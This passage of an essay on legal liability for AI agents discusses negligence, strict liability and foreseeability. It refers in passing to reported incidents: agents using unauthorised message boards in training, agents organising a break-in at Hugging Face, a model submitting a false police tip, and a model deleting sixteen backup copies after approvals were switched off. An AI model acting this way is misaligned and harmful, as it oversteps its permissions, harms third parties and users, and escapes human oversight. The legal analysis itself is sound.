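The law has long held people responsible for things they didn't do themselves. An employer can be liable for harm caused at work by an employee, who is plainly an agent. A dog's owner can be liable for a bite, and a reservoir's owner for a flood, though a reservoir has no agency. The details vary between legal systems, but none of these rules requires the liable person to have wanted the harm. Florida has also sued OpenAI over other alleged harms. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists claims that include negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care, and strict liability, which can apply without such a failure.

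A model's behaviour can still affect a legal case because it bears on what the developer could have foreseen. A company might argue that nobody could have expected its agents to organise an attack. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, and METR notes that OpenAI itself said agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The more reliably a model gets around obstacles, the harder it is for its developer to call the next incident unforeseeable, so evidence of agency in this sense would strengthen the case against the company.

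Legal rules that depend on a person's knowledge or intent fit these cases less well. Knowingly giving the police false information may be an offence, but in the Philadelphia case nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip until September, and it is unclear whether the model knew anything in the relevant sense. A negligence claim would avoid this problem because it depends on whether a careful company would have let a model submit forms unsupervised.

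The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would address such gaps by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Such a rule would apply to the break-in at Hugging Face whether the agents had goals or merely continued text, because the company was a third party and OpenAI hadn't intended the attack.

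The lost backups would be a harder case. The office was the system's user, so it might not count as a third party, although a client whose records were in the sixteen deleted copies might. A court would also have to decide whose intention counts. The employee never meant to lose the copies, but the developer had trained the model to complete the tasks people give it, and whoever switched off the approvals had let it act without confirmation.
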